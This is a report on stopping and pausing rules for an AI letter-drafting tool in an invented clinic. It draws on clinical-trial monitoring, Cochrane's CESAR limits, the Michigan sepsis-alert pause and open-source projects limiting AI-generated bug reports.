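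The more often researchers check a trial's results, the more likely an ineffective treatment is to pass the threshold at some point, even under a Bayesian rule. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) shows this by simulation. Some statisticians have argued that Bayesian trials need no adjustment for repeated looks, because the probability depends only on the data and the prior. Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues agree about the probability, but find that repeated looks still affect the decisions based on it. With a completely uninformative prior, the Bayesian and ordinary rules make identical decisions and therefore produce the same false alarms. The study covered conclusions about benefit, but the same reasoning applies to a rule that checks for harm every week. Before using either kind of rule, the clinic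 should simulate it over as many weeks as it expects to use it.

### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

Trials often stop for harm on evidence that would be far too weak to stop for benefit. Pedroza, Tyson and colleagues (2016), in *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop*, give an example in which a monitoring committee would consider stopping for benefit only if the probability of a worthwhile effect were 99%, starting from a sceptical prior. A 70% probability of harm would be enough, even starting from an optimistic prior. *Safety and impact of eculizumab withdrawal* describes a trial that takes patients with a rare disease off an expensive drug. The trial stops for harm when the probability of harm reaches 80%, but stops because patients are doing better than expected only when that probability is below 5%. In the simulations, the benefit rule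 never stopped the trial.

The argument for this imbalance is that keeping a bad tool does more harm than pausing a good one. If the invented clinic pauses a good tool for a week, it loses 58 hours of saved time. If it keeps using a bad one, patients get wrong doses. Choosing a limit of three errors in 50 instead of four adds about 18 hours of pauses per half-year. But the clinic then catches a jump to a 5% error rate two weeks sooner, which spares about 48 patients a serious error. If each of those errors takes ten hours to put right, the stricter limit saves time on average when the chance of such a jump in a half-year is more than about 4%. If each takes one hour, the chance has to be nearly 40%, but this leaves out the harm to the patients.

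The case for pausing without waiting for conventional statistical proof is stronger when numbers are small. Walløe and colleagues argue that the usual 5% significance level is too strict when there are few observations, and that results at 10% or even 15% can be informative. If a clinic with 50 letters a week waited for results to reach the 5% level, more patients would usually be hurt before it paused.

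This argument has limits. Pedroza and colleagues point out that wrongly judging a good treatment harmful can hurt a very large number of future patients. For a related reason, the monitoring committee of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone therapy after the menopause, waited for very strong evidence of harm. *Early Stopping in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* (Morain, Carrithers and colleagues, 2021) explains that the therapy was already in wide use, and weaker evidence might not have persuaded doctors to stop prescribing it. The committee might have stopped the study sooner if the treatment had been new.

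A clinic can pause its own AI arm on less evidence than a drug trial would need, because it can reverse the decision and does not have to persuade anyone else. This holds only if the fallback is safe. If handwritten letters had more serious errors than AI-assisted ones, or if the pause delayed urgent letters by weeks, pausing would put patients at greater risk. Decisions in the tool's favour, such as closing the comparison arm, should need much stronger evidence, because the clinic would then have nothing to compare the tool with.

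### Cochrane's limits for AI tools

The best real example of limits set in advance for AI suggestions comes from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question and combine their results. Its CESAR study tests AI tools on updates of real reviews. The study's protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), borrows the design of platform trials, which test several treatments against one comparison group and can drop or add treatments during the trial.

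Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and put five more on a reserve list. Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describe a plan to use the two chosen tools in 10 to 15 review updates. For each of three tasks (screening abstracts, screening full articles and extracting data), the study compares people working alone, people working with an AI tool, and the tool working alone.

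Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, published these limits in June:

| Measure | Remove the tool if its score is | Also remove it if even the optimistic end of the 95% interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: share of eligible studies found | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text screening: share of ineligible studies excluded | below 50% | below 60% |
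| Data extraction: sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2% |

A tool also has to meet limits of 57 and 75 on a standard 100-point usability questionnaire. Gartlehner's slides from earlier in the year had slightly different extraction limits of 90% and 98% for sensitivity and 2.5% for the second limit on major errors. Changing limits is reasonable before anyone has seen results, but much harder to defend afterwards.

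The two columns deal with different situations. If a tool finds 45 of 50 eligible studies, its score of 90% is above the first limit and the interval reaches about 96%, so the tool stays in use because it might still be good enough. If it finds 180 of 200, the score is the same but the interval reaches only about 94%, so use of the tool stops. The first column makes no allowance for chance. A tool that really finds 90% of studies would score below 80% on a set of ten about 7% of the time, so applying that limit to a single small review would be harsh.

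The limit on major errors needs more careful wording. Flemyng explains that a tool should be removed when even the most optimistic estimate falls short. For errors, the lower end of the interval is the optimistic one, but the published table uses the upper end for every measure. Taken literally, the table would rule out a tool that made no major errors in 150 items, because the upper end of its interval would still be about 2.4%. Presumably nobody intends this, but two people applying the rule could reach opposite decisions.

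Restricting the limit to major errors makes sense because people make many minor ones. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that about 15% of the data items that people extract for reviews contain errors, mostly minor. In CESAR, a major error badly compromises the data and could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected. A moderate error might affect the interpretation but would not lead to a wrong conclusion.

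The limits are fixed numbers, so a tool can meet them without matching the people in the comparison arm. The limits for sensitivity come from a survey of what people who produce reviews expect. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as good enough. A survey is a sensible starting point, but people may expect more from an AI tool than they achieve themselves. Once the results are available, comparing the human teams' performance with the same limits would show whether those teams would have met them.

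CESAR measures how long each task takes from the start to a verified output, which rightly includes the checking, but it sets no limit on that time. A tool that was accurate and pleasant to use could therefore stay in the study even if it took longer than working by hand. Flemyng tells review teams that an inefficient process could be a reason not to go ahead with a tool, but this is advice about choosing tools, separate from CESAR's limits. An organisation that buys AI to save time should also set a limit on time.

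It is less clear who makes the final decision. In a public comment on an early version of the protocol, Bertolucci asked whether removing a tool would depend on fixed criteria or mainly on the study's Adjudication and Data Monitoring Committee. Under Flemyng's table, the study must stop using a tool that crosses either limit, which partly answers the question. The table does not specify whether the committee could keep the tool anyway.

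Cochrane planned the first interim analyses for mid-2026. In its September methods report, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later in the year, so CESAR is an example of how to write limits but does not yet provide evidence that they work.

### Binding rules or a committee's judgement

Large clinical trials usually have a *data monitoring committee*, a group of independent experts who see the results for each arm during the trial and recommend whether to continue. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* advises sponsors to set safety criteria in advance to guide these committees.

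The trial that Pedroza and colleagues reanalysed is a good argument for using judgement as well as fixed limits. It tested deeper and longer cooling in newborn babies whose brains had been short of oxygen. The committee reviewed safety after the first 50 babies and then after every 25, using Pocock boundaries. At the eighth review, 7% of babies had died with standard cooling and 14% to 17% in the other three groups. No safety boundary had been crossed, so a committee that could only apply the boundaries would have kept enrolling babies. This committee asked for an extra calculation, which put the chance of eventually showing fewer deaths at 2%, and the trial stopped at half its planned size.

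The decision was also open to challenge because it relied on judgement. The calculation was not in the protocol. Deaths with standard cooling were unusually low compared with 19% in an earlier trial, so part of the difference may have been due to chance. Pedroza and colleagues found that two of the three groups crossed a Bayesian limit for futility, but they chose that limit after the trial had ended.

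Binding rules can also fail. *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab*, which tested two drugs against a bone cancer, had a rule that required the trial to stop if two of the first nine patients had serious side effects. The trial reached that limit, and the researchers replaced the rule through a formal amendment. If the true rate of such side effects were one in ten, two or more of nine patients would have them 23% of the time, so a limit this low can easily be reached by chance. An amendment is at least public, but people are more likely to distrust a rule that researchers rewrite just after it is triggered.

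Conflicts of interest make a fixed rule more valuable. Gartlehner discloses in his slides that RTI International, one of his employers, has invested in the company behind Nested Knowledge, and that he has no personal stake in it. If CESAR keeps that tool after a close decision, it can defend the choice much better with a limit published beforehand than with a committee's assurance. The reserve list also helps, because the study can continue after a tool is removed.

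For a clinic, the best arrangement is probably an automatic pause that nobody can waive, with the committee free to pause earlier. Once the letters have stopped going out, the committee can use its judgement on the harder question of what the errors mean. An automatic rule would be too rigid for ending a drug trial, which is hard to restart, but it suits a pause, which is easy to reverse. The committee could be as small as a clinician from another department, someone who understands the audit figures and a patient representative, as long as none of them answers to the manager who wants the saving.

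### Harms that appear late or unevenly

A *pragmatic trial* tests an intervention in ordinary care, often using routine records. Most tests of AI tools in a working service are pragmatic trials. Morain and colleagues warn that safety data from health records are rarely available in real time to the committee monitoring the trial, so it can be impossible to judge safety during the trial. *Monitoring in pragmatic trials lessons from the NIH pragmatic trials collaboratory* (2025), which draws on 32 such trials, recommends regular checks on data quality as well as outcomes.

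Delay is a serious problem for a rule based on complaints. The London patient learned of his false diabetes diagnosis only when he was invited to eye screening. If complaints reached the invented clinic an average of eight weeks after a letter, the clinic would send another 4,800 letters before it heard about a typical error. Clinicians notice the saved typing on the first day, so an early comparison of benefits and errors will tend to make the tool look better than it is.

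The arms can also differ in how closely they are monitored. Morain and colleagues give the example of a trial in which staff are in regular contact with one group but rely on health records for the other. Staff will find more harms in the first group even if both are equally safe. *Decisions About Early Termination*, a chapter by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, makes the same point about differences in reporting. An AI arm could easily have this problem if its letters tell patients that AI helped write them and ask for reports of mistakes. Patients might then report 80% of the errors, compared with 40% in the comparison arm. The AI arm would seem to have twice as many errors even if the true rates were identical.

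Audits avoid most of this, because auditors can read letters from both arms within days and in the same way. They are a better basis for an automatic pause than complaints, which can still prompt the committee to look more closely. But auditors will not find a patient who misunderstood a correct letter, or one whose urgent letter waited behind a queue of drafts. To find these patients, the clinic would have to follow up some patients in both arms, asking the same questions at the same intervals.

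Another remedy is to go slowly while late results come in. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* describes a trial that monitors patients for complications for 90 days after treatment. The trial suspends enrolment if two of the first three patients have complications, and it also pauses enrolment once six patients have joined, to wait for the early results. The invented clinic could similarly limit the AI arm to 20 letters a day for its first two months. If 5% of the tool's letters contained serious errors that only complaints could reveal, about 40 patients would have received a faulty letter by the end of the eighth week, compared with 240 at full volume.

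## Pausing when the checking load exceeds a limit

An AI arm can stay within its error limits and still waste staff time, so the invented clinic also needs limits on the checking workload. If the drafts became harder to check, careful reviewers could keep escaped errors at three per 100 letters by spending ten minutes on each check, but the clinic would then be better off writing its letters by hand.

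### What each measure misses

| Measure | Normal value in the invented clinic | What it misses | How people can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time per letter | 4 minutes | Growth in the number of letters | Rushing the check, or leaving a letter open |
| Repair rate | 15% of drafts | Errors that reviewers overlook, and slow checks of good drafts | Correcting drafts without recording it |
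| Utilisation | 87% | Work that reviewers skip or take home | Counting hours that reviewers spend on other duties |
| Age of the oldest unchecked letter | Under a day | Letters that reviewers skimmed | Skimming the oldest letters, or reissuing a draft to restart its clock |
| Overtime | None | Unpaid evening work | Discouraging staff from claiming it |
| Net saving against the comparison arm | 5.8 minutes a letter | Sudden changes | Giving the AI arm the easy letters |

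Software can record checking time every day, and the clinic can compare it with its break-even of 9.8 minutes. The record has to include time spent reading, which a log of edits leaves out. Checking can also take longer because the AI has improved. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and his team checks reports of possible security flaws that outsiders often find with AI. Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days and that better ones take longer. If checking time rises, the clinic should find out what reviewers are spending it on before concluding that the drafts have got worse.

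A repair rate of 25% would fill the clinic's 12 hours of reviewer time, although the rate would have to reach 87.5% to eliminate the saving. Utilisation combines checking, repair and volume, so it shows the shortage of time sooner, provided it is calculated from the hours reviewers actually have. In the earlier example, phone calls left only 10.5 of the 12 hours, so a manager who still counted 12 would report 87% utilisation when the true figure was 99%.

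The age of the oldest letter is useful for finding a letter that everybody has avoided, but it can be a very slow warning of overload. If the clinic grew to 144 letters a day and reviewers took them in order, the backlog would take about 25 working days to reach a full day's work, even though utilisation would be 104% on the first day.

Overtime can show work that is missing from the rota, but only if people record it. If three reviewers each work half an hour unpaid and don't record it, 13.5 hours of load can look like 12. The clinic could compare their overtime claims with the times they approved letters.

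Net saving matters most to the business case, but it is too noisy for a weekly limit. Suppose staff write five randomly chosen letters a week by hand, and the writing times have a standard deviation of six minutes. The weekly average then has a standard error of 2.7 minutes, so a fall in the saving from 5.8 minutes to 2.8 could easily be chance. Over 13 weeks, the standard error falls to about 0.7 minutes. The clinic could use net saving to revise its limits each quarter, and use checking time and utilisation from day to day.

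### Placing the limit below break-even

With a limit of 7 minutes of checking per letter, the clinic pauses while the AI arm still saves 2.8 minutes a letter, or 5.6 hours a day. This margin gives the clinic time to notice a rise in checking time, confirm that it is real and bring back handwritten letters before checking reaches 9.8 minutes, the point at which the AI arm no longer saves time.

The margin is smaller if the clinic counts more of its costs:

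| Costs counted | Checking time at which the saving ends |
|---|---|
| Instruction, checking and repair | 9.8 minutes |
| The same, plus spare reviewer time at 87% utilisation | 8.3 minutes |
| The same, plus an hour for each of three extra escaped errors per 100 letters | 6.8 minutes |

When all of these costs are included, a limit of 7 minutes is too high. If a typical escaped error takes only ten minutes to correct, the saving ends when checking takes about 8.1 minutes, so a limit of 7 still works. The clinic should estimate the cost of its escaped errors before choosing a limit.

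As checks take longer, the reviewers also run out of time long before the clinic stops saving time overall. At 4.8 minutes a check, the work would fill all 12 hours on the checking rota, and at 7 minutes it would take 16.4 hours a day. The clinic would still save time at that point because clinicians spend much less time writing, but someone would have to move the saved hours onto the checking rota. A separate limit on utilisation, perhaps 95% for three days in a row, could prompt the manager to add hours or reduce the number of AI letters before a pause becomes necessary.

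### A cumulative-sum chart for checking time

If the clinic paused whenever the daily mean passed 7 minutes, one bad day could halt the AI arm. A *cumulative-sum chart* instead responds to a rise that lasts. Each day the clinic calculates

total today = the larger of 0 and (total yesterday + today's mean checking time − 5.5)

and pauses when the total reaches 6. The figure of 5.5 is halfway between the normal four minutes and the seven that the clinic wants to catch, which is the usual way to choose it.

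| Day | Lasting rise: mean checking time | Running total | One bad day: mean checking time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 0 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| 2 | 7 minutes | 1.5 | 9 minutes | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7 minutes | 3.0 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| 4 | 7 minutes | 4.5 | 4 minutes | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 6.0, so pause | 4 minutes | 0 |

Four days at 7 minutes trigger the pause. A single day at 9 minutes does not, but two in a row would, because they add 7 to the total.

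The total never falls below zero, so a run of days with short checking times can't delay a later pause. Without this limit, 20 days at 4 minutes would bring the total to −30, and checking time could then stay at 7 minutes for 24 days before the clinic paused.

The limit on utilisation covers two cases that the chart does not. First, the chart never responds to a lasting rise that stays at or below 5.5 minutes a check. At five minutes, the load would be 12.4 hours a day and a backlog would grow, but the chart's total would stay at zero. Second, the chart does not protect reviewers while its total is rising. In four days at 7 minutes a check, they would fall almost 18 hours behind if nobody helped.

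### Noisy days and learning periods

Daily means vary even when nothing has changed, so the chart will sometimes cause a false pause, as any limit will if someone checks it often enough. How often depends on the standard deviation of the daily mean. These are approximate figures for a normal mean of four minutes:

| Standard deviation of the daily mean | Average time between false pauses | Average time to catch a lasting rise to 7 minutes |
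|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 15,000 working days | 5 days |
| 2 minutes | 450 working days | 5 days |
| 3 minutes | 40 working days | 4 days |

The calculation assumes that the means are normally distributed and that each day is independent of the last. In practice, slow days tend to cluster in difficult weeks, so false pauses will be more common than calculated.

With 120 letters a day, most differences between letters average out. If the checking time for single letters had a standard deviation of six minutes, the daily mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 minutes. For a service with ten letters a day, it would be 1.9 minutes, and one letter left open for an hour would add 5.6 minutes to that day's mean. A small service could update its chart after every 50 letters instead of every day. The rule should state from the start any reasons for leaving out a day, such as a computer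 failure, or people will find reasons to leave out days that look bad.

New reviewers are slow, and so are experienced reviewers using a new tool. If checks took 8 minutes in the first week, the chart would trigger a pause on the third day. The clinic could start with a higher reference value, such as 9 minutes in the first week, 8 in the second, 7 in the third and 6 in the fourth, and then use 5.5. If checks stayed at 8 minutes, the chart's total would reach 5 by the end of the third week, and the clinic would pause on the first day of the fourth.

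The clinic has to fix the length of the learning period in advance. A manager who can extend it will be tempted to do so when the tool is failing to improve, and if every software update started a new period, the limit on checking load could be suspended almost permanently. Limits on errors and breaches should apply from the first day. Starting with 20 AI letters a day, which the clinic might do anyway while it waits for late complaints, would also keep the load to about three hours, even at eight minutes a check.

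### Why an upper limit needs a lower one

Checking load also falls when reviewers rush their checks. In the invented clinic, two-minute checks would cut the load from 10.4 hours a day to 5.7 but more than double the number of letters sent with an error. Utilisation would fall to 47% and the apparent saving would rise to 8.1 minutes a letter, so the service would appear to be doing well against every upper limit.

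An upper limit on average checking time can encourage reviewers who like the tool to hurry, because they know that slow checks will get it paused. Reviewers who dislike the tool can leave letters open to raise the average.

The clinic can keep a second chart for short checks. It adds up each day's shortfall below three minutes, again without letting the total fall below zero, and does an audit when the total reaches 2. Two days at two minutes would be enough. This trigger is more sensitive than the one for a pause because a false alarm wastes less time. An audit of 50 letters takes about eight hours, whereas a week's pause loses the 58 hours the clinic would have saved.

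A drop in checking time should lead to an audit before any pause, because better drafts can also shorten checks. The repair rate is only weak evidence of the cause. If reviewers spend half as long but still repair 15% of drafts, they may have become quicker at finding errors, or the drafts may have got worse while the checks became less thorough. The audit should include the original drafts and finish within a few days. If the auditors find that reviewers are missing far more errors than before, the clinic should use its error limits to decide whether to pause.

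### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospitals paused the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI tool, in April 2020 because nurses reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable. The model estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospitals' committee on clinical AI, explains that the score gives the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours and that Michigan used an alert threshold of 6. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 admission.

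In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared weeks that fell about three weeks before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share.

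The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. The model may have worked less well for patients with a new disease, or it may have correctly found more people at risk. Either way, nurses had more alerts to handle during an emergency. We can't tell from these data whether the pause harmed anyone by removing useful warnings, though Wong and colleagues note that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to reliably improve outcomes.

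Staff reports, rather than a preset threshold, appear to have prompted the pause. A threshold might not have worked faster. Across the 24 hospitals, alerts averaged about 920 a day in the eight weeks before the first cases. They were 13% above that average in the third week of the outbreak and 48% above it in the fourth. A check at the end of each week against a limit of 20% above average would have given a warning only after the fourth week, when Michigan had already acted. A limit of 10% would have done so a week earlier. These figures combine all 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's count would vary more.

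A threshold protects staff who are too busy to complain, or whose complaints nobody collects. The clinic should use both a threshold and staff reports. If any two of its three reviewers report that they cannot finish their checks properly, the clinic could review the workload that day, whatever the chart shows. Singh also argues that hospitals need a way to anticipate high alert volumes, since even well-resourced ones have a limited capacity to respond.

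### Intake caps and tighter triage

When the problem is volume, a service can often reduce the number of AI suggestions without stopping them. The number that reviewers can handle is

daily cap = reviewer time × planned utilisation ÷ (checking time + average repair time)

If checks in the invented clinic rose to 7 minutes, 12 hours of reviewer time at 87% utilisation would be enough to check 76 letters. Clinicians would write the other 44 by hand, which would take 8.8 hours, and the clinic would still save about 3.5 hours a day compared with writing every letter by hand. A cap does not make each letter quicker to check, so the clinic should keep running the cumulative-sum chart. Otherwise it could keep lowering its cap for months without investigating why the drafts had become so slow to check.

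A cap on each person is easier to administer than a cap on the total, but less reliable. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will let each author appear on at most five submissions for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made papers much easier to produce, and a flood of them would prevent the 99-member committee from discussing each one meaningfully. The previous two meetings had about 800 submissions each. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without the new policies.

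STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, slightly above that range. The cap may have prevented a larger rise, but it cannot limit the total if more people submit. Even if only one committee member read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read. The conference also requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work, which makes it harder to submit a paper that nobody involved understands.

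ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, links how many submissions it considers to how many reviewers it has. It caps each author at 20 papers and limits submissions that have no reviewer among their authors. The year before, it rejected a quarter of such submissions without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. It also found that many were excellent, so the limit will probably keep out some good work by newcomers.

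A cap can block the most important item. In June, Apple limited how many security reports one researcher can have open at once. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, describes a seven-person firm that had found more than 50 possible flaws in three weeks with help from ChatGPT. The cap initially stopped the firm from reporting a real flaw in the Mac's screen-sharing feature, which Apple later fixed. Researchers can ask for more capacity, and STOC lets authors request an exception by email. The problem is easier for the clinic because letters above its cap are still written by hand.

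Under tighter triage, a suggestion must meet a standard before anyone reviews it. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), GitHub now requires security reports to include a working demonstration of the flaw. The clinic could use software to return any draft that does not link each dose to its source record. This moves some of the work back to the AI system or the person using it, but a draft with correct links can still omit an allergy.

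### Open-source projects that closed their intake

Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have had to limit AI-assisted reports over the past year. Unlike a clinic, they do not control how many suggestions other people's AI tools produce, and volume can rise very quickly. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, which handles security reports for many companies, more than quadrupled in three weeks in March. A service that accepts submissions from anyone and reviews its load once a month would notice such a rise too late.

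The curl project tried several milder steps before it closed its intake. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the project received three or four reports a week and had seven people to assess them. According to Security.NL's *Curl ontving als gevolg van AI bijna alleen nog maar fake bugmeldingen* (2026), under 5% of reports in 2025 described a genuine vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

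Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but the Linux news site LWN reports that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and none identified a vulnerability. The project then stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

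The reports improved, but more kept coming. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, after about four months of heavy pressure. The announcement gave a date and time for reopening, exempted customers with paid support, and delayed the next release by two weeks to give the team time for the backlog. As at Michigan, the reviewers said they had too much work, and the decision does not appear to have involved a numerical limit. The break was risky because anyone without a support contract who found a serious flaw in July had to wait until August to report it.

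Reports were arriving slowly three weeks after reopening, according to Stenberg's weekly update of August 23, 2026. But by the October 9 update, the project had a record 24 vulnerabilities waiting for a single release. Later that month about ten reports arrived each day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. The pause let the maintainers rest, but it could not limit how many reports outsiders sent afterward.

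The curl project later limited each contributor to two open code changes, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg, update of October 24, 2026). It also now handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public and keeps only the more serious ones private (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More than 90% of recent submissions were not serious enough to stay private. Handling them in public does not reduce the work per report, but it lets more people share it. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws. Stenberg accepts this because the maintainers could not carry on as before.

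Google also moved from tighter triage to a pause. In March it began requiring stronger proof for reports on open-source software (*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, CSO Online, 2026). From October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source reward programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Reports already in the queue were unaffected, and Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

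Limiting who may submit work can reduce the checking load, but the remaining submissions still need to be checked. GitHub now lets projects accept code changes only from approved collaborators. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that two of the best-known recent attacks on open-source software came through accounts that were already trusted. A clinic would take a similar risk if it responded to overload by sending out its most experienced clinicians' letters unchecked.

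## Carrying out a pause and deciding whether to restart

A limit on errors or checking load protects patients only if staff can stop the AI arm quickly and still get the letters out.

### The steps of a pause

In the invented clinic, any reviewer or auditor may pause the AI arm without asking permission. They see problems first, and an unnecessary half-day pause would lose only about six hours of saved time. If they had to ask the manager who promised the board a saving, they might delay pausing. Whoever calls the pause records the time and the reason.

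Someone then switches off new drafts in the software, because clinicians who are in consultations will miss an email asking them to stop. The clinic keeps the recordings, transcripts and logs, which it will need to find the cause. It also tells staff not to use other AI tools instead, because a clinician who pastes notes into a public chatbot is relying on a tool that nobody at the clinic has audited.

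How the clinic handles drafts already waiting depends on why it paused. If errors triggered the pause, the clinic sets aside the drafts and any approved letters it has not yet sent, and clinicians write those letters from the record. Reviewers should not finish checking the queue first, because the same check has just let too many errors through. They will be tempted to, since writing 30 letters from the record takes six hours, while checking 30 drafts would take 2.6. If the clinic paused because of the checking workload, as Michigan's hospitals did with their sepsis alerts, the drafts may be no worse than usual and reviewers can finish them at a normal pace.

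After a pause for errors, the clinic rechecks the letters it has sent since the last audit that stayed within the limit. Each week's audit finishes on the following Wednesday. If the audit finds a third serious error that day, the clinic will have sent about 960 letters since the last audit within the limit, and auditors will have read only 50 of them. Reading the other 910 would take 152 hours. If 5% of those 910 contain a serious error, about 45 patients could get the wrong treatment or follow-up.

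Few clinics can spare 152 hours, so staff should first recheck the letters most likely to contain errors. If the known errors are all wrong doses, software can compare every dose with the prescribing record, and staff can start with the mismatches. They should also read a random sample of the other letters, in case the AI was making a second kind of mistake. The last good audit may have missed the start of the problem, because a week with a 5% error rate has a 54% chance of passing. If the earliest letters in the recheck contain errors, the clinic should go back another week.

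Clinicians need to hear about the pause at once because they will be writing the letters, and patients need to know that their letters may be late. The supplier needs to know too, because it may have seen the same fault elsewhere. Anyone who received a letter with a serious error needs a correction, by phone if they may already be taking the wrong dose.

### Fallback capacity

Writing all 120 letters by hand takes 24 staff hours a day, compared with 12.4 hours with AI. Suppose the clinic has cut its staffing for letters to 13 hours a day, which is less than the 14 it needs for instruction and protected checking time. During a full pause it can send 65 letters a day, so 55 a day pile up.

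| Staff hours a day | Letters sent a day during a full pause | Letters waiting after five days | Working days to catch up after restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 | 275 | about 47 |
| 16 | 80 | 200 | about 6 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 2 |
| 24 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Recovery is slow with 13 staff hours a day because the clinic can produce only about 126 AI-assisted letters daily, six more than it needs. During the nine weeks of recovery, reviewers would be under pressure to shorten their checks on a tool that had recently failed. Three more staff hours a day would cut the recovery to just over a week.

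A manager who expects a nine-week backlog will look for reasons not to pause, so the clinic effectively has no stopping rule. The clinic should also be ready to use the fallback even if the tool is good, because its weekly error limit has a 30% chance of causing a false pause within six months.

The clinic could cover the 11 hours a day without keeping staff idle, either by using staff whose other work can wait a week or by arranging overtime in advance. It has to do this before it commits the saved hours to extra appointments. It should also decide which letters go first. If 30 of the day's letters are urgent, even 13 hours is enough to send them all on time.

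A service can also lose its AI tool to an outage. In November 2025, an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without AI for four days. The clinic would need the same fallback staff for an outage as for a pause.

### Pausing part of the work

A partial pause stops AI drafts only for the kind of letter that has gone wrong. Each letter that goes back to handwriting takes another 5.8 minutes, so the number the clinic can move without creating a backlog is

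letters moved per day = (staff minutes available − 744) ÷ 5.8

where 744 is the number of minutes that all 120 letters take with AI. With 13 staff hours, the clinic can move only six letters a day. With 16 hours it can move 37, and with 20 hours 78.

Suppose all the serious errors were in letters that change a medicine, and the clinic sends 35 of these a day. With 16 staff hours, the clinic could write those 35 by hand and use AI for the rest, whereas a full pause would leave 40 letters a day unsent.

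A partial pause may miss other letters affected by the same fault. If medicines normally account for 60% of serious errors, three errors in a row will all involve medicines 22% of the time, even when there is no specific problem with medicines. It is usually safer to start with a full pause and narrow it once the recheck has shown which letters are sound. Releasing a letter without review always calls for a full pause, because the control that failed covers every letter.

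The clinic could instead keep the AI running and have a second reviewer check every letter. The work would then total about 20 hours a day, less than during a full pause, but the second reviewer would also miss errors copied into the draft from a faulty transcript.

### Loss of unaided skill

These figures assume that clinicians can still write a letter in 12 minutes. If they are out of practice and need 14, the full day's letters take 28 hours, and a clinic with 13 staff hours sends 55 a day instead of 65. The letters may also contain more errors than before.

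The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which began using AI on some days but not others in late 2021. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of cases in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

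The doctors may have lost skill or concentration, but their patients and workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas.

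*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway, who were followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Without AI, the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before that period and 30.0% after it.

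This result does not rule out a loss. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the interval extends down to about 23%, which would be nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but they had gained about 17 months of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

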